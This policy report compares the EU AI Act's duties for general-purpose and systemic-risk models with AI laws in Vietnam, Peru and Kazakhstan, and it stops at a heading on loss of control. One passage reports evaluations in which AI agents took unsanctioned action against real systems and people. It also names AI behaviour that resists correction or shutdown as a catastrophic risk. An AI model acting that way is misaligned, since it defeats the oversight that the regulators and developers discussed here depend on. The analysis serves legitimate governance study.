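# The absence of frontier and general-purpose model rules in developing countries' AI laws

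## What the EU AI Act asks of AI uses and of AI models

A law on artificial intelligence can regulate how AI products are used, the models underneath them, or both. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the EU AI Act) does both. It sorts uses of AI into levels of risk, so software for ranking job applicants is subject to stricter requirements than a spam filter. A separate chapter covers the makers of general-purpose models, which are large models that can do many tasks and that other firms build into their own products.

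Many developing countries have borrowed from the Act, and their laws are commonly described as adopting its risk levels but leaving out its chapter on general-purpose models. That description can be checked against seven countries: Vietnam, Peru and Kazakhstan, which have enacted AI laws, and Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Chile, which have bills pending. The omission would matter most for catastrophic risk, the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage.

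This report uses "developing country" in the United Nations' sense, though the UN keeps no single list. Its trade and development body, UNCTAD, counts Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Asia apart from Israel, Japan and South Korea, which includes all seven countries. Kazakhstan is the marginal case, since the UN's economic affairs department has long classed it among the "economies in transition". UNCTAD also counts China as a developing economy, but Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that developers in the United States and China build most of the leading general-purpose models. China can regulate such developers at home, while Vietnam and Kenya have to deal with models built by foreign companies that may have no office in the country.

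### Duties that follow the use

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The Library of Congress, in *European Union* (2021), described the draft's approach as based on risks "ranging from unacceptable to minimal", and the final law keeps this scale of risk.

The Act's strictest rules are outright bans. Article 5, in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (an archive's unofficial copy of the 2024 text), lists eight banned practices, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, indiscriminate scraping of faces to build recognition databases, and software that infers the emotions of workers or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use real-time biometric identification in public places only for a few purposes, such as searching for an abducted person.

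The next category is high-risk uses, and a system can qualify in two ways under Article 6. The first is that the AI is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU rules already require an outside body to check. The second is that its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education, critical infrastructure and border control. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but one that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider (whoever develops a system or supplies it under its own name) must manage the system's risks throughout its life and ensure it is assessed for conformity with the Act before sale. For most listed uses, the provider makes that assessment itself.

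Below these levels, the Act requires only disclosure. Under Article 50, providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a form that software can detect. A deployer, the firm or agency that uses a system in its own work, must disclose deepfakes. Uses outside these levels carry almost no duties.

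The Act sorts AI systems mainly by their "intended purpose", which is the use the provider names in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

### Duties that follow the model

The 2021 draft contained only this first track. Its opening article, which the Council of the EU (the ministers of the member states) reproduced in a working document, lists bans, requirements for high-risk systems, transparency rules and market surveillance. The adopted version of this article adds an item on general-purpose AI models. The addition came during a long negotiation, as generative AI spread. According to the European Sources Online chronology, the Council fixed its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, the two reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, and the Act was published in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. A ministry or legislature outside the EU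 that used the Commission's draft as its template therefore had no chapter on models to copy.

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products. Such models are typically trained on large amounts of data. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, a model becomes a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Because "significant generality" is vague, officials have added numerical criteria. One recital suggests at least a billion parameters, the values adjusted during training. The European Commission's guidelines use more than 10^23 training operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) together with the ability to generate language.

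The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. They must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give the firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Developers who publish their model's parameters under a free licence, along with information on its architecture and use, are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk.

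The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models and can spread at scale. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard changes as models advance. To make this workable, the European Commission's *Article 51* sets a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

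Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for classification, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but the classification stands if the Commission finds the argument insufficiently supported. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, using criteria that include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. It must publish a list of models with systemic risk. The provider of a designated model can request a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons.

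Four further duties then apply under Article 55, in AGORA's copy. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, which include adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level";
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft, leaks and attack.

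Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with these duties. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained its powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus did not change the substance of Articles 51 to 53, and the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 has the same thresholds and duties as the 2024 text.

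### What levels of use can miss

Schwab and colleagues give the core of the argument for a second track. A model acquires its capabilities in training, and every system built on it inherits them. Because one model serves many purposes, nobody can see the full range of its capabilities from any single application.

Suppose a developer trains a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. A bank uses it to answer customers' questions, and a recruitment firm uses it to rank applicants. Under the use-based levels, the supplier of the recruitment tool has to study the risks of ranking applicants, such as bias and unexplained rejections. The bank's chatbot has to identify itself as a machine. Both products contain the knowledge about pathogens, but neither firm has a reason to look for it, and probably neither has staff who could.

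A longer list of uses would not help much. Nobody markets a product for making pathogens, so regulators have no intended purpose to classify. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the areas the annex already names.

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as the intended purpose, but only for risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system or through technical information. A strict regulator might read this broadly enough to ask the recruitment firm what else its tool can do. The firm can filter some requests, but it cannot retrain a model that belongs to another company. The duty also covers only high-risk systems, and misuse is more likely to happen when someone reaches the same model through an ordinary chat window, which is a product at the disclosure level. The rules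 for that level do not require filters or account monitoring, although these can stop a good deal of harm.

Some recent evidence also supports examining the model directly. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. Because these were tests, they do not show how often agents act this way in ordinary use. But the evaluators found the behaviour because they were testing what the models could do, and a duty tied to the purpose of one product would not have required anyone to run such tests.

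The main catastrophic risks are of this kind. Schwab and colleagues, drawing on the International AI Safety Report 2026 (an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio), list help with developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capability, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. All three appear in some form among the systemic risks in recital 110. The recital also covers disinformation and discriminatory content, so the Act's concept of systemic risk extends beyond catastrophic risk. It is narrower in another respect, because the duty in Article 55 concerns risks at Union level and would be a poor fit for a danger that fell mainly on Kenya's power grid.

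The first track is still needed. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends heavily on the applicants, the job and the employer, and an employment regulator is better placed to judge that than a model evaluator. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes frontier rules as a layer on top of sectoral ones, which leaves each regulator to handle the harms it understands. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, classes both the EU Act and Brazil's bill as hybrids of rules on applications and rules on technology.

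### An example model

The pathogen example needs numbers, so that one case can run through all seven countries' laws. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a fragment of a word in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

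Let the model have 400 billion parameters and let its developer train it on 15 trillion tokens, about the amount that Caputo gives for leading models in early 2025. Then:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The result is 3.6 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but little more than a third of 10^26, the threshold for a frontier model in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers. EU law therefore presumes that the model carries systemic risk, while SB 53 does not count it as a frontier model. In the ordinary sense, a frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability, and by late 2026 a model of this size has probably fallen behind that limit.

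In the example, the developer is a foreign company with no office in the country whose law is being examined. It sells access to its model over the internet, and a local bank and a local recruitment firm build the model into their products. Before release, the developer's own tests showed that the model gives a novice real help with a pathogen.

### The weakness of compute thresholds

Compute is an imperfect stand-in for capability. Caputo objects that compute thresholds took shape when developers improved models mainly by using more data and hardware in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers have since found gains in "reasoning", where the model uses more computation on each question at the time of use. The EU's count covers pretraining, the generation of synthetic data and fine-tuning, all before deployment. It excludes computation at the time of use, unless a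 regulator reads the phrase "used for its training" very broadly. Two models with the same count could therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

Caputo was writing when several developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest large training runs. He thought the era of pretraining might be ending, though he noted that others disagreed. His objection depends only on part of the progress now coming from sources other than pretraining.

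The threshold can also become outdated as training methods improve, because a dangerous capability that once required 10^25 operations may later require far fewer. The EU's legislators foresaw this and required the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary. The Commission had not changed it by July 2026, though it describes the threshold as "currently under review".

A compute threshold still has practical advantages. Developers must reserve hardware long in advance, so they know before training ends whether they will cross it, and an authority can apply the rule without first running many tests. It also limits the burden to a few rich companies. Caputo expects officials to rely on the threshold more than the word "presumption" implies, because they have scarce resources and need a cutoff. A regulator in a poorer country, with fewer engineers, would have even more reason to want one.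 A threshold seems to work as a first filter, but a law that relies on it alone will probably miss some models that matter.

### Five questions for each law

The example model turns a comparison of legal texts into five questions:

1. Does the law name a class of models, separate from products and uses?
2. Who bears the duty: the provider of the model, or the firms that build on it and use it?
3. Does anything apply before release?
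4. Does a dangerous capability trigger anything?
5. Must someone report serious incidents, and to whom?

The EU AI Act explicitly covers general-purpose models and places the duties in Articles 53 and 55 on the model's provider, which settles the first two questions. The answers to the other three are less clear-cut.

The Act takes the form of a product law that applies from release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development until a model reaches the market, and under recital 97 the duties for models begin at that point. But the duty to notify can arise during training, and recital 114 calls for evaluating a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". The developer of the example model would therefore have to notify the Commission and test the model before any European customer could buy access. The Act is unclear about models that a company keeps for itself.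 Recital 97 exempts some purely internal uses but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

A dangerous capability affects a model's classification only indirectly. The classification depends on general capability, with compute as its proxy, and no article in the chapter makes the ability to help with a pathogen a trigger. Once the example model is in the upper class, its developer must mitigate the risk found in testing, but Articles 51 to 55 do not forbid release outright. A smaller model with the same ability, trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, would not be presumed to belong in that class. Its developer would have the duties in Article 55 only if an evaluation showed high-impact capabilities or the Commission designated the model.

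The Act requires the provider to report an incident only if it causes actual harm: a death or serious damage to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not count, a gap that Schwab and colleagues also note in their account of earlier work on the Act and SB 53. The provider reports to the AI Office, which is the Commission's unit for AI, and where appropriate to the authorities of member states. If the example model helped someone cause deaths in Peru, Article 55 would not entitle any Peruvian ministry to the report.

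## Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026

Vietnam's law entitles Vietnamese authorities to such reports and requires them from a model's developer as well as from the firms that use the model. The National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence, No. 134/2025/QH15, on 10 December 2025. Nearly 91 per cent of 434 lawmakers voted in favour, according to the regulatory news service MLex in *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties* (2025). The law took effect on 1 March 2026.

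*New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, a briefing by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, describes much of the law's conceptual framework as taken from the EU AI Act. Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, also sees the resemblance but finds many differences. The main difference for catastrophic risk is that the Vietnamese law imposes no duties specific to makers of general-purpose models, although its early drafts did.

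### Three levels of risk for systems

The Vietnamese Government's news service (VGP) published an official English translation, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in July 2026. Under Article 3, a developer is anyone who "designs, builds, trains, tests, or fine-tunes" all or part of a model, algorithm or AI system, and who directly controls the technical methods, the training data or the parameters. A provider puts an AI system on the market or into use under its own name, whoever built it. The definition of a developer does not distinguish models by size or capability, so it covers both a company that trains a very large model and a student who fine-tunes a small one. Most of the law's detailed duties fall on providers and deployers, and concern AI systems.

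Article 9 sorts those systems into three risk levels. High-risk systems could cause significant harm to life, health, legitimate rights and interests, the public interest or national security. Medium-risk systems could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with a machine or machine-made content. All other systems are low-risk.

Vietnam's law turns the EU's top level, banned uses, into a separate list of prohibited acts in Article 7. The article bans developing, supplying or using an AI system to break the law, systematically deceive people, exploit vulnerable groups, or spread false content that could seriously harm national security or public order. It also bans obstructing human oversight. A person who used the example model to make a pathogen would break Article 7, but the developer would not, even though its own tests had revealed the danger, because the prohibition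 depends on purpose and the developer trained the model for general use.

Under Article 10, providers classify their own systems. Before a medium- or high-risk system goes into service, the provider must prepare a file supporting the classification and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through a national online portal. A provider that cannot decide on the risk level may ask the ministry for guidance. If inspectors find errors or dishonest declarations, the authorities must require a new classification, more documents or a temporary suspension.

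A high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment under Article 13 before anyone may use it. The Prime Minister issues a list of high-risk systems that specifies which ones an outside body must certify. Providers may assess other high-risk systems themselves. The assessment checks compliance with Article 14, which requires the provider to manage risks, control data quality, keep technical files and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it and intervene.

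Under Article 14, a provider explaining its system to the authorities also need only describe it at the level of functions, without disclosing source code, detailed algorithms, parameter sets or trade secrets. Article 15 repeats this protection for medium-risk systems. The protection seems to have limits, though. Article 28 requires companies under inspection to hand over training data, logs and other information that inspectors need to find the cause of an incident, and Article 31 requires officials to keep source code confidential, which suggests that they can sometimes obtain it.

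No article directs anyone to look for dangerous capabilities, and this is probably a bigger obstacle to finding them than the secrecy rules. An evaluator can learn a good deal by questioning a model through its ordinary interface. Article 10 lets independent organisations assess medium-risk systems, so the authorities could arrange such a test of a chatbot.

### The model duties in the October drafts

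The law mentions general-purpose models only as something for the state to support. Article 16 lists them, with foundation models and models for Vietnamese and minority languages, among the public infrastructure that the state will fund and operate. Article 18 gives priority to research on them. Neither article imposes a safety duty on their makers, and no article sets a threshold for capability or training compute.

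The Ministry of Science and Technology released its draft in early October 2025, only a month after announcing the project (Dinh, 2025, *Vietnam draft AI law outlines risk-based obligations for AI providers*). The draft took a different approach from the final law. It included rules on general-purpose models that Baker McKenzie (2025) described as modelled on EU concepts, and the text supports that description.

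The 6 October version of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025) ("Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence") defined a general-purpose model in nearly the same words as the EU. It required providers to meet versions of the EU's basic duties before release, except for the summary of training content. Models with systemic risk were subject to further duties, which closely followed the EU's. The Government was to set a training-compute threshold within six months of the law taking effect.

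The 10 October version of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025) replaced the compute figure with a broader technical threshold that could cover a model's scale, computing capacity or range of application. It also gave the authorities stronger powers. If they had reasonable grounds to fear serious harm, they could order the provider to reduce the risk within a deadline or suspend supply of the model while they reassessed it. They could also recall or ban a model that broke these rules or caused serious consequences.

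| | Draft of 6 October 2025 | Draft of 10 October 2025 | Law of 10 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | Yes, on providers | Yes, on developers and providers | None |
| Ways into the stricter class | Training compute above a set figure; large impact in Vietnam; designation | High-impact capabilities; a technical threshold; designation | No such class |
| Notice to the authorities before release | If the model passes the compute figure | If the model meets the capability test or the technical threshold | Only for medium-risk and high-risk systems |
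| Activity by foreign companies | Covered if its results affect the Vietnamese market or users, wherever it takes place | Covered if it affects people, organisations or systems in Vietnam | Covered if the company takes part in AI activities in Vietnam |

The example model would probably have fallen into the stricter class under either draft. If the Government had copied the EU's compute threshold, the model would have exceeded it. If it had set a higher one, a national AI commission chaired by the Prime Minister could still have designated the model. The developer would then have had to carry out adversarial testing and reduce the serious risks it found. Under the 10 October version, the pathogen result could have justified a suspension before the model had hurt anyone.

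These duties disappeared between 10 October and the vote two months later. At some point in that period, MLex's *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms* reported a new draft that cut the obligations for general-purpose models. The Government of Vietnam's formal submission to the National Assembly, *Tờ trình dự án, dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), is dated 7 November. A draft marked as submitted for approval, which circulates in English as the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), no longer defines a general-purpose model. Its articles on classification, incidents and high-risk systems closely match those in the final law.

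The systemic-risk category may have survived for a while in the National Assembly's own work. The Assembly library's record for two early drafts, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo lần 1, 2* (2025), lists "rủi ro hệ thống" as a keyword. The October drafts used this term for systemic risk, although a librarian could also have meant the risk of systems in general.

The drafters' reason for removing the duties is not established. Pressure to lighten the law for foreign companies is a plausible one. In mid-October, *AI ambitions test Vietnam's balance between innovation, state control* (Yoo and Dinh, 2025) reported experts' warnings that the draft's sweeping provisions and penalties could discourage foreign investment and slow innovation. The later draft that MLex described also dropped data-localisation and registration requirements for foreign providers. By late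 November, the National Assembly was considering a flexible framework law, according to *Developing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (Ninh, 2025). Such a law suits short general duties better than a detailed chapter on models. But the draft that cut the model duties also introduced fines of up to 2 per cent of global revenue, so the drafters were not simply giving foreign firms what they wanted. Lawmakers removed those fines before the final vote.

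Article 33 of the new law repeals Chapter IV and four other provisions of the Law on Digital Technology Industry, which the National Assembly had passed earlier in 2025. Baker McKenzie describes this as replacing the earlier law's entire general framework for AI, so that framework cannot supply the model duties missing from the new law.

### The example model under the final law

The example model's training compute has no legal effect in Vietnam. The developer does not have to calculate or report it, and the law does not place the model in any special class.

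The two local firms have most of the duties. Each puts a product into use under its own name, which makes it a provider even though a foreign company trained the model. The bank's chatbot is probably medium-risk, because customers might mistake it for a person. The bank must classify it, notify the ministry and make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. The recruitment tool could be high-risk, because an unfair ranking can significantly harm an applicant's interests. If so, the recruitment firm would need a conformity assessment before using it.

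AI systems already running on 1 March 2026 have extra time to comply. Baker McKenzie gives the deadlines as 1 March 2027 for most systems and 1 September 2027 for those in health, education and finance. An existing recruitment tool would have until the first date and an existing bank chatbot until the second. Article 35 lets the authorities suspend or stop one of these older systems during its grace period if they judge that it poses a risk of serious harm, even if no one has been harmed yet. This is the law's most direct power to act early, but it doesn't cover newer systems or continue after the deadline.

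Article 9 could be read as covering dangerous capabilities, because it defines a high-risk system by the harm that the system is capable of causing. A chatbot that can help a novice obtain a pathogen is capable of significant harm to life, so on a literal reading it is high-risk even if the bank uses it only to answer questions about accounts. However, the article bases classification on criteria such as the sector, the range of users and the scale of impact, and the Prime Minister's list may determine whether particular kinds of system are high-risk. A list organised by use would keep the bank's chatbot out of the high-risk category.

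The bank must also classify its own product without knowing anything about the developer's tests. The October drafts would have required the developer to pass on information about the model's abilities and risks. The final law has no equivalent duty, so the only company that knows about the pathogen result can withhold it from the firms that must judge the risk.

The developer might itself count as a provider, because it sells access under its own name and a model that answers questions over the internet fits the law's definition of an AI system. That definition is broad, covering machine-based systems that turn inputs into content, recommendations or decisions. The developer would then have to classify its service before offering it in Vietnam. If the service were high-risk, the developer would also need a conformity assessment and, under Article 14, a legal contact point in the country.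 If the system required outside certification, the developer would need a commercial presence or an authorised representative there.

The law's wording and drafting history count against this reading. Article 3 mentions models in its definition of a developer but only systems in its definition of a provider. Both October drafts explicitly included general-purpose models in the definition of a provider, but the drafters deleted those words when they removed the model duties. The ministry could perhaps still treat paid access to a model as a system, but the developer would have a good argument against this. That argument would be much weaker if the developer offered its own chat application to Vietnamese users, because a finished application is plainly a system.

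### The duty to report incidents

Article 12 is the only article that explicitly gives developers a positive duty to keep AI safe. It makes developers, providers, deployers and users responsible for safety, security and reliability, and for promptly detecting and correcting incidents that could cause harm. When a serious incident occurs, the developer and the provider must quickly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it promptly and help with the response. The authorities can require suspension, recall or a new assessment.

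A serious incident is an event during the operation of an AI system that causes, or poses a risk of causing, significant harm to interests such as life, health, property, cybersecurity and public order. Disruption of information systems critical to national security also counts. The definition is wider than the EU's, which requires actual harm, but how much wider depends partly on the translation. The official translation uses "poses a risk of causing", while another English version, LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), uses "is likely to cause", a stricter test that would exclude many near misses.

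The developer discovers the example model's pathogen problem in testing, before the model is on sale and before any system built on it is operating in Vietnam. The problem is also a lasting ability of the model, which is hard to call an event. The developer therefore has no clear duty to tell Vietnam about it, either when the test is done or when the model is released.

Suppose that, after release, a customer persuades the bank's chatbot to give detailed instructions for producing the pathogen, but nobody has yet acted on them. This event occurs during operation and poses a risk to life, so the bank would have to report it, the developer would have to respond and notify the authorities, and the ministry could require the bank to suspend the chatbot. The Vietnamese law is stricter here than the EU Act, which would not require a report at this stage.

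The duty helps only if someone notices the conversation, and the bank has little reason to look. The developer is better placed to notice because it can look for patterns across all the products that use its model. A strict regulator could read its responsibility for "promptly detecting" incidents as a duty to monitor for misuse, but Article 12 does not set a standard for monitoring, require any test or fix a deadline for the first report. A developer that did not monitor its service could argue that it did not know about the incident, and careful developers would probably monitor theirs even without this law.

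The version of 10 October would have required developers and providers to act and notify the authorities after technical failures, wrong results or unexpected behaviour. It would have covered an AI agent that ignored its instructions without doing any damage. The final law covers the same behaviour only if it poses a risk of significant harm. This change means officials receive fewer reports about trivial errors, but they also lose early evidence about systems that resist control.

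Foreign developers may also dispute whether the law applies to them. Article 2 covers foreign organisations that take part in AI activities in Vietnam. Article 1 defines those activities as the research, development, supply, deployment and use of AI systems (National Assembly of Vietnam, *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, 2025, Vietnamese original). Selling a Vietnamese bank access to a model looks like supply in Vietnam. The developer could argue that it trained the model abroad and supplied only the model, while the bank supplied the system. Vietnamese authorities would have good reason to reject that argument, because it would leave the word "developer" in Article 12 with little effect on foreign companies.

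Their case would be weaker against the developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A Vietnamese firm could build a product on such a model without a contract with the developer. The drafts addressed this by covering foreign activity with effects in Vietnam, but the final text has no such clause. Even a cooperative developer could not recall copies already downloaded.

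Vietnam would have difficulty enforcing the law against a company with no office in the country. Among foreign providers, only those with high-risk systems must have a local contact point. Under Article 29, if a high-risk system causes damage although everyone followed the rules, the deployer pays the victims first and may then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer, subject to their contract. The recruitment firm could therefore end up paying for a fault in a model it could not inspect. Officials could stop the local product much more easily than they could change the foreign model, but the same model would remain available elsewhere.

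### What decrees can change

The statute leaves the details of classification, notification, incident reporting, conformity assessment, high-risk duties and fines to secondary rules from the Government. The Prime Minister decides which systems go on the high-risk list. Baker McKenzie notes that several vague points need further clarification from the Government.

A decree under Article 12 could strengthen the duty to report serious incidents without changing the statute. It could set reporting deadlines and specify that a model's instructions for making a weapon count as a serious incident even if nobody acts on them. The duty would still apply only after the model was in use.

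The classification rules offer a way to act earlier. Article 9 refers to the range of users and the scale of a system's impact, so the Government could treat a general chat service with millions of users as high-risk. The Prime Minister could put such services on the list of systems that need outside certification. A foreign developer that ran one would then need an assessment before launch and a representative in Vietnam. The assessors could test for dangerous capabilities when they review the provider's risk management.

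Article 16 makes the Prime Minister responsible for another list, which covers important applications in essential sectors that must run on national AI infrastructure. This requirement could keep a model available only from foreign servers out of those applications, but it would not affect access to the model through an ordinary chat window.

Restoring the October scheme by decree would be harder. The articles on classification and conformity assessment cover systems rather than models, and the National Assembly seems to have removed the legal basis for requiring every maker of a large model to notify the ministry. Without that basis, a developer that only sold other firms access to its model could avoid the rules that apply before release.

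## The AI laws of Peru and Kazakhstan

The AI laws in force in Peru and Kazakhstan contain no duties for general-purpose models. Vietnam's drafters wrote such duties but later deleted them. Unlike Vietnam's law, neither Peru's nor Kazakhstan's requires developers to report serious incidents. Kazakhstan's law comes closer than Peru's to addressing the example model's pathogen problem, because it requires the owners of all AI systems to consider how people might misuse them.

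### Banned and high-risk uses in Peru

Peru's Law 31814, the *Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (Congreso de la República, 2023), is a short statute that promotes AI, lists principles and names the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, in the prime minister's office, as the national authority. The detailed rules are in a regulation that the prime minister's office issued in September 2025, the *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros, 2025).

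The statute uses the phrase "general purpose" only when it defines AI as a whole as an emerging general-purpose technology. The regulation mentions neither general-purpose models nor generative AI. It rarely refers to AI models, and mostly to encourage them. Article 21, for example, has the secretariat promote awards for developers who release models openly, if they respect security, privacy and the ethical use of data.

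Article 23 bans AI systems intended for any of six groups of purposes, including manipulating people's decisions, mass surveillance without a legal basis, and predicting from a personality profile that someone will commit a crime. The ban most relevant to catastrophic risk covers autonomous lethal capability in civilian life, meaning decisions made without human supervision that can injure or kill. The example model would not fall under this ban, because its developer did not intend it to kill anyone and because a person would still make the decision after the model explained how to make a pathogen.

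Article 24 lists high-risk uses, including managing critical national assets, assessing schoolchildren, hiring and dismissing workers, scoring credit and guiding medical diagnosis. A final item covers any other use that endangers life, safety or rights and either carries a high probability of discrimination or is very complex for people to supervise. The supervision criterion could apply to an AI agent that works faster than its overseers can follow, which is the closest the regulation comes to addressing loss of control. But the criterion describes a use, so it would apply to an agent in a particular job and not to the underlying model.

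### What Peruvian developers must do, and when

Article 6 defines a developer as anyone who designs, programs or trains an AI-based system, and an implementer as anyone who integrates or deploys one. The regulation mostly gives both the same duties without dividing the work between them.

It treats public bodies much more strictly than companies. A ministry must assess the impact of a high-risk system before developing or implementing it, and must audit the security of any AI system before putting it into service. For companies, the impact assessment is voluntary. Private developers and implementers of high-risk systems must keep a record of how the system works and what data it uses, explain its purpose to users, and provide human oversight of important decisions in sectors such as health and finance.

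Article 31.2 comes closest to a model-level duty. It requires every private developer or implementer, at any level of risk, to have clear policies and procedures for security, privacy, transparency and accountability. These must follow the regulation's principles, one of which, in Article 7, is that systems should minimise the risk of misuse. The secretariat, which can issue binding opinions on what the AI rules mean, could therefore conclude that a company selling a chatbot needs a policy on dangerous requests.

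Even then, a written policy might be enough to comply. Article 31.2 requires no tests and sets no standard for test results. It applies to systems rather than models, whatever their size or capability.

The regulation took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the law firm Osterling's bulletin *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), but most of these duties apply later. Private uses in health, education, justice, security, the economy and finance had until September 2026. Transport, commerce and employment have until September 2027, and production, agriculture, energy and mining until September 2028. Everything else has until September 2029. Small firms get two years and microenterprises three. An energy company that uses AI to run part of the power grid, a high-risk use, can therefore wait until 2028. A general chat service that belongs to no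 listed sector could wait until 2029.

### The example model in Peru

The recruitment firm's tool is high-risk, so the firm must keep the record and tell applicants what the tool does. It does not have to assess the tool first. The oversight rule lists health, education, justice, finance and access to basic services, but not employment, so it may not apply to this tool.

The bank's chatbot falls into the catch-all class of "acceptable" risk. The detailed transparency duty in Article 25 covers only high-risk systems, so the bank has no clear duty to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. It would have that duty in the EU or Vietnam. Neither firm has to look for dangerous capabilities.

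The developer could argue that the regulation does not apply to it. Article 3 covers private organisations that belong to Peru's National Digital Transformation System, and no article deals with foreign suppliers or requires them to appoint a local representative. Even if the regulation did apply, the developer would not have to tell Peru about the model's release or the pathogen result.

Neither text requires companies to report incidents. Public bodies must manage AI incidents within their own information-security systems, and members of the public can alert the secretariat through an online channel. Article 5 of the 2023 statute requires the secretariat to inform Congress's Intelligence Commission immediately of serious threats to national cybersecurity, but developers don't have to report such threats to the secretariat.

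The secretariat can demand information about banned and high-risk systems and issue technical alerts. It refers suspected violations to other authorities, such as the data protection agency, which can impose penalties under their own powers. A later bill in Peru's Congress would make breaches of the AI rules punishable under existing sectoral regimes. This would clarify the law without creating a penalty specific to AI.

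The secretariat may also issue standards and guidelines. Its ethical guidelines were due in about June 2026, and a national AI strategy was due in September. The secretariat could recommend capability testing in such documents, but Peru would have to amend the regulation before it could require testing specifically for large models.

### Peru's penalties for crimes committed with AI

The regulation exempts the use of AI for personal purposes, so it may not apply to someone who asks a chatbot at home for help with a pathogen, but criminal law does. Congreso de la República's *Ley que modifica el Código Penal, Decreto Legislativo 635* (2025), or Law 32314, makes the use of AI an aggravating circumstance for crimes in general, unless the offence already takes it into account. For computer crimes, judges can exceed the normal maximum sentence by up to a third. The law also refers to AI in particular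 offences, including child sexual abuse material, defamation, and fraud that uses someone's cloned voice or image.

This is the only Peruvian provision here that would clearly apply if someone used the example model in a biological attack or a large cyberattack. It punishes the offender after the crime and puts no duty on the company whose model was used. Someone planning mass murder already faces a long sentence, so a longer one probably adds little deterrence in catastrophic cases, though it may matter more for fraud.

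### How Kazakhstan classifies AI systems

President Tokayev signed Kazakhstan's law *On Artificial Intelligence* on 17 November 2025, and it took effect on 18 January 2026. *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) describes it as the first specialised AI statute in the Eurasian Economic Union, the trade bloc that includes Russia.

Like many laws modeled partly on the EU's, Article 17 has three levels of risk, but it defines them by what would happen if a system's operation were disrupted or stopped. For a minimal-risk system, this would barely affect users. For a medium-risk system, it could make users less efficient or cause moral harm or material damage. For a high-risk system, it could cause an emergency or seriously damage national security, the economy, infrastructure or human life.

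This test measures how much people depend on a system. It works for software that controls a power grid, but it misses a model that is dangerous because it works well, such as a chatbot that explains how to make pathogens, since nobody would be hurt if the chatbot went offline. Owners classify their systems under the general rules for information technology, which may explain the emphasis on failure.

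Kazakhstan also classifies systems as open, closed or local. An open system has an architecture and parameters that anyone may use and modify, which would include many products built on open-weight models. The rules for open systems cover access to restricted data, not what an open model can do.

### Autonomy and loss of control

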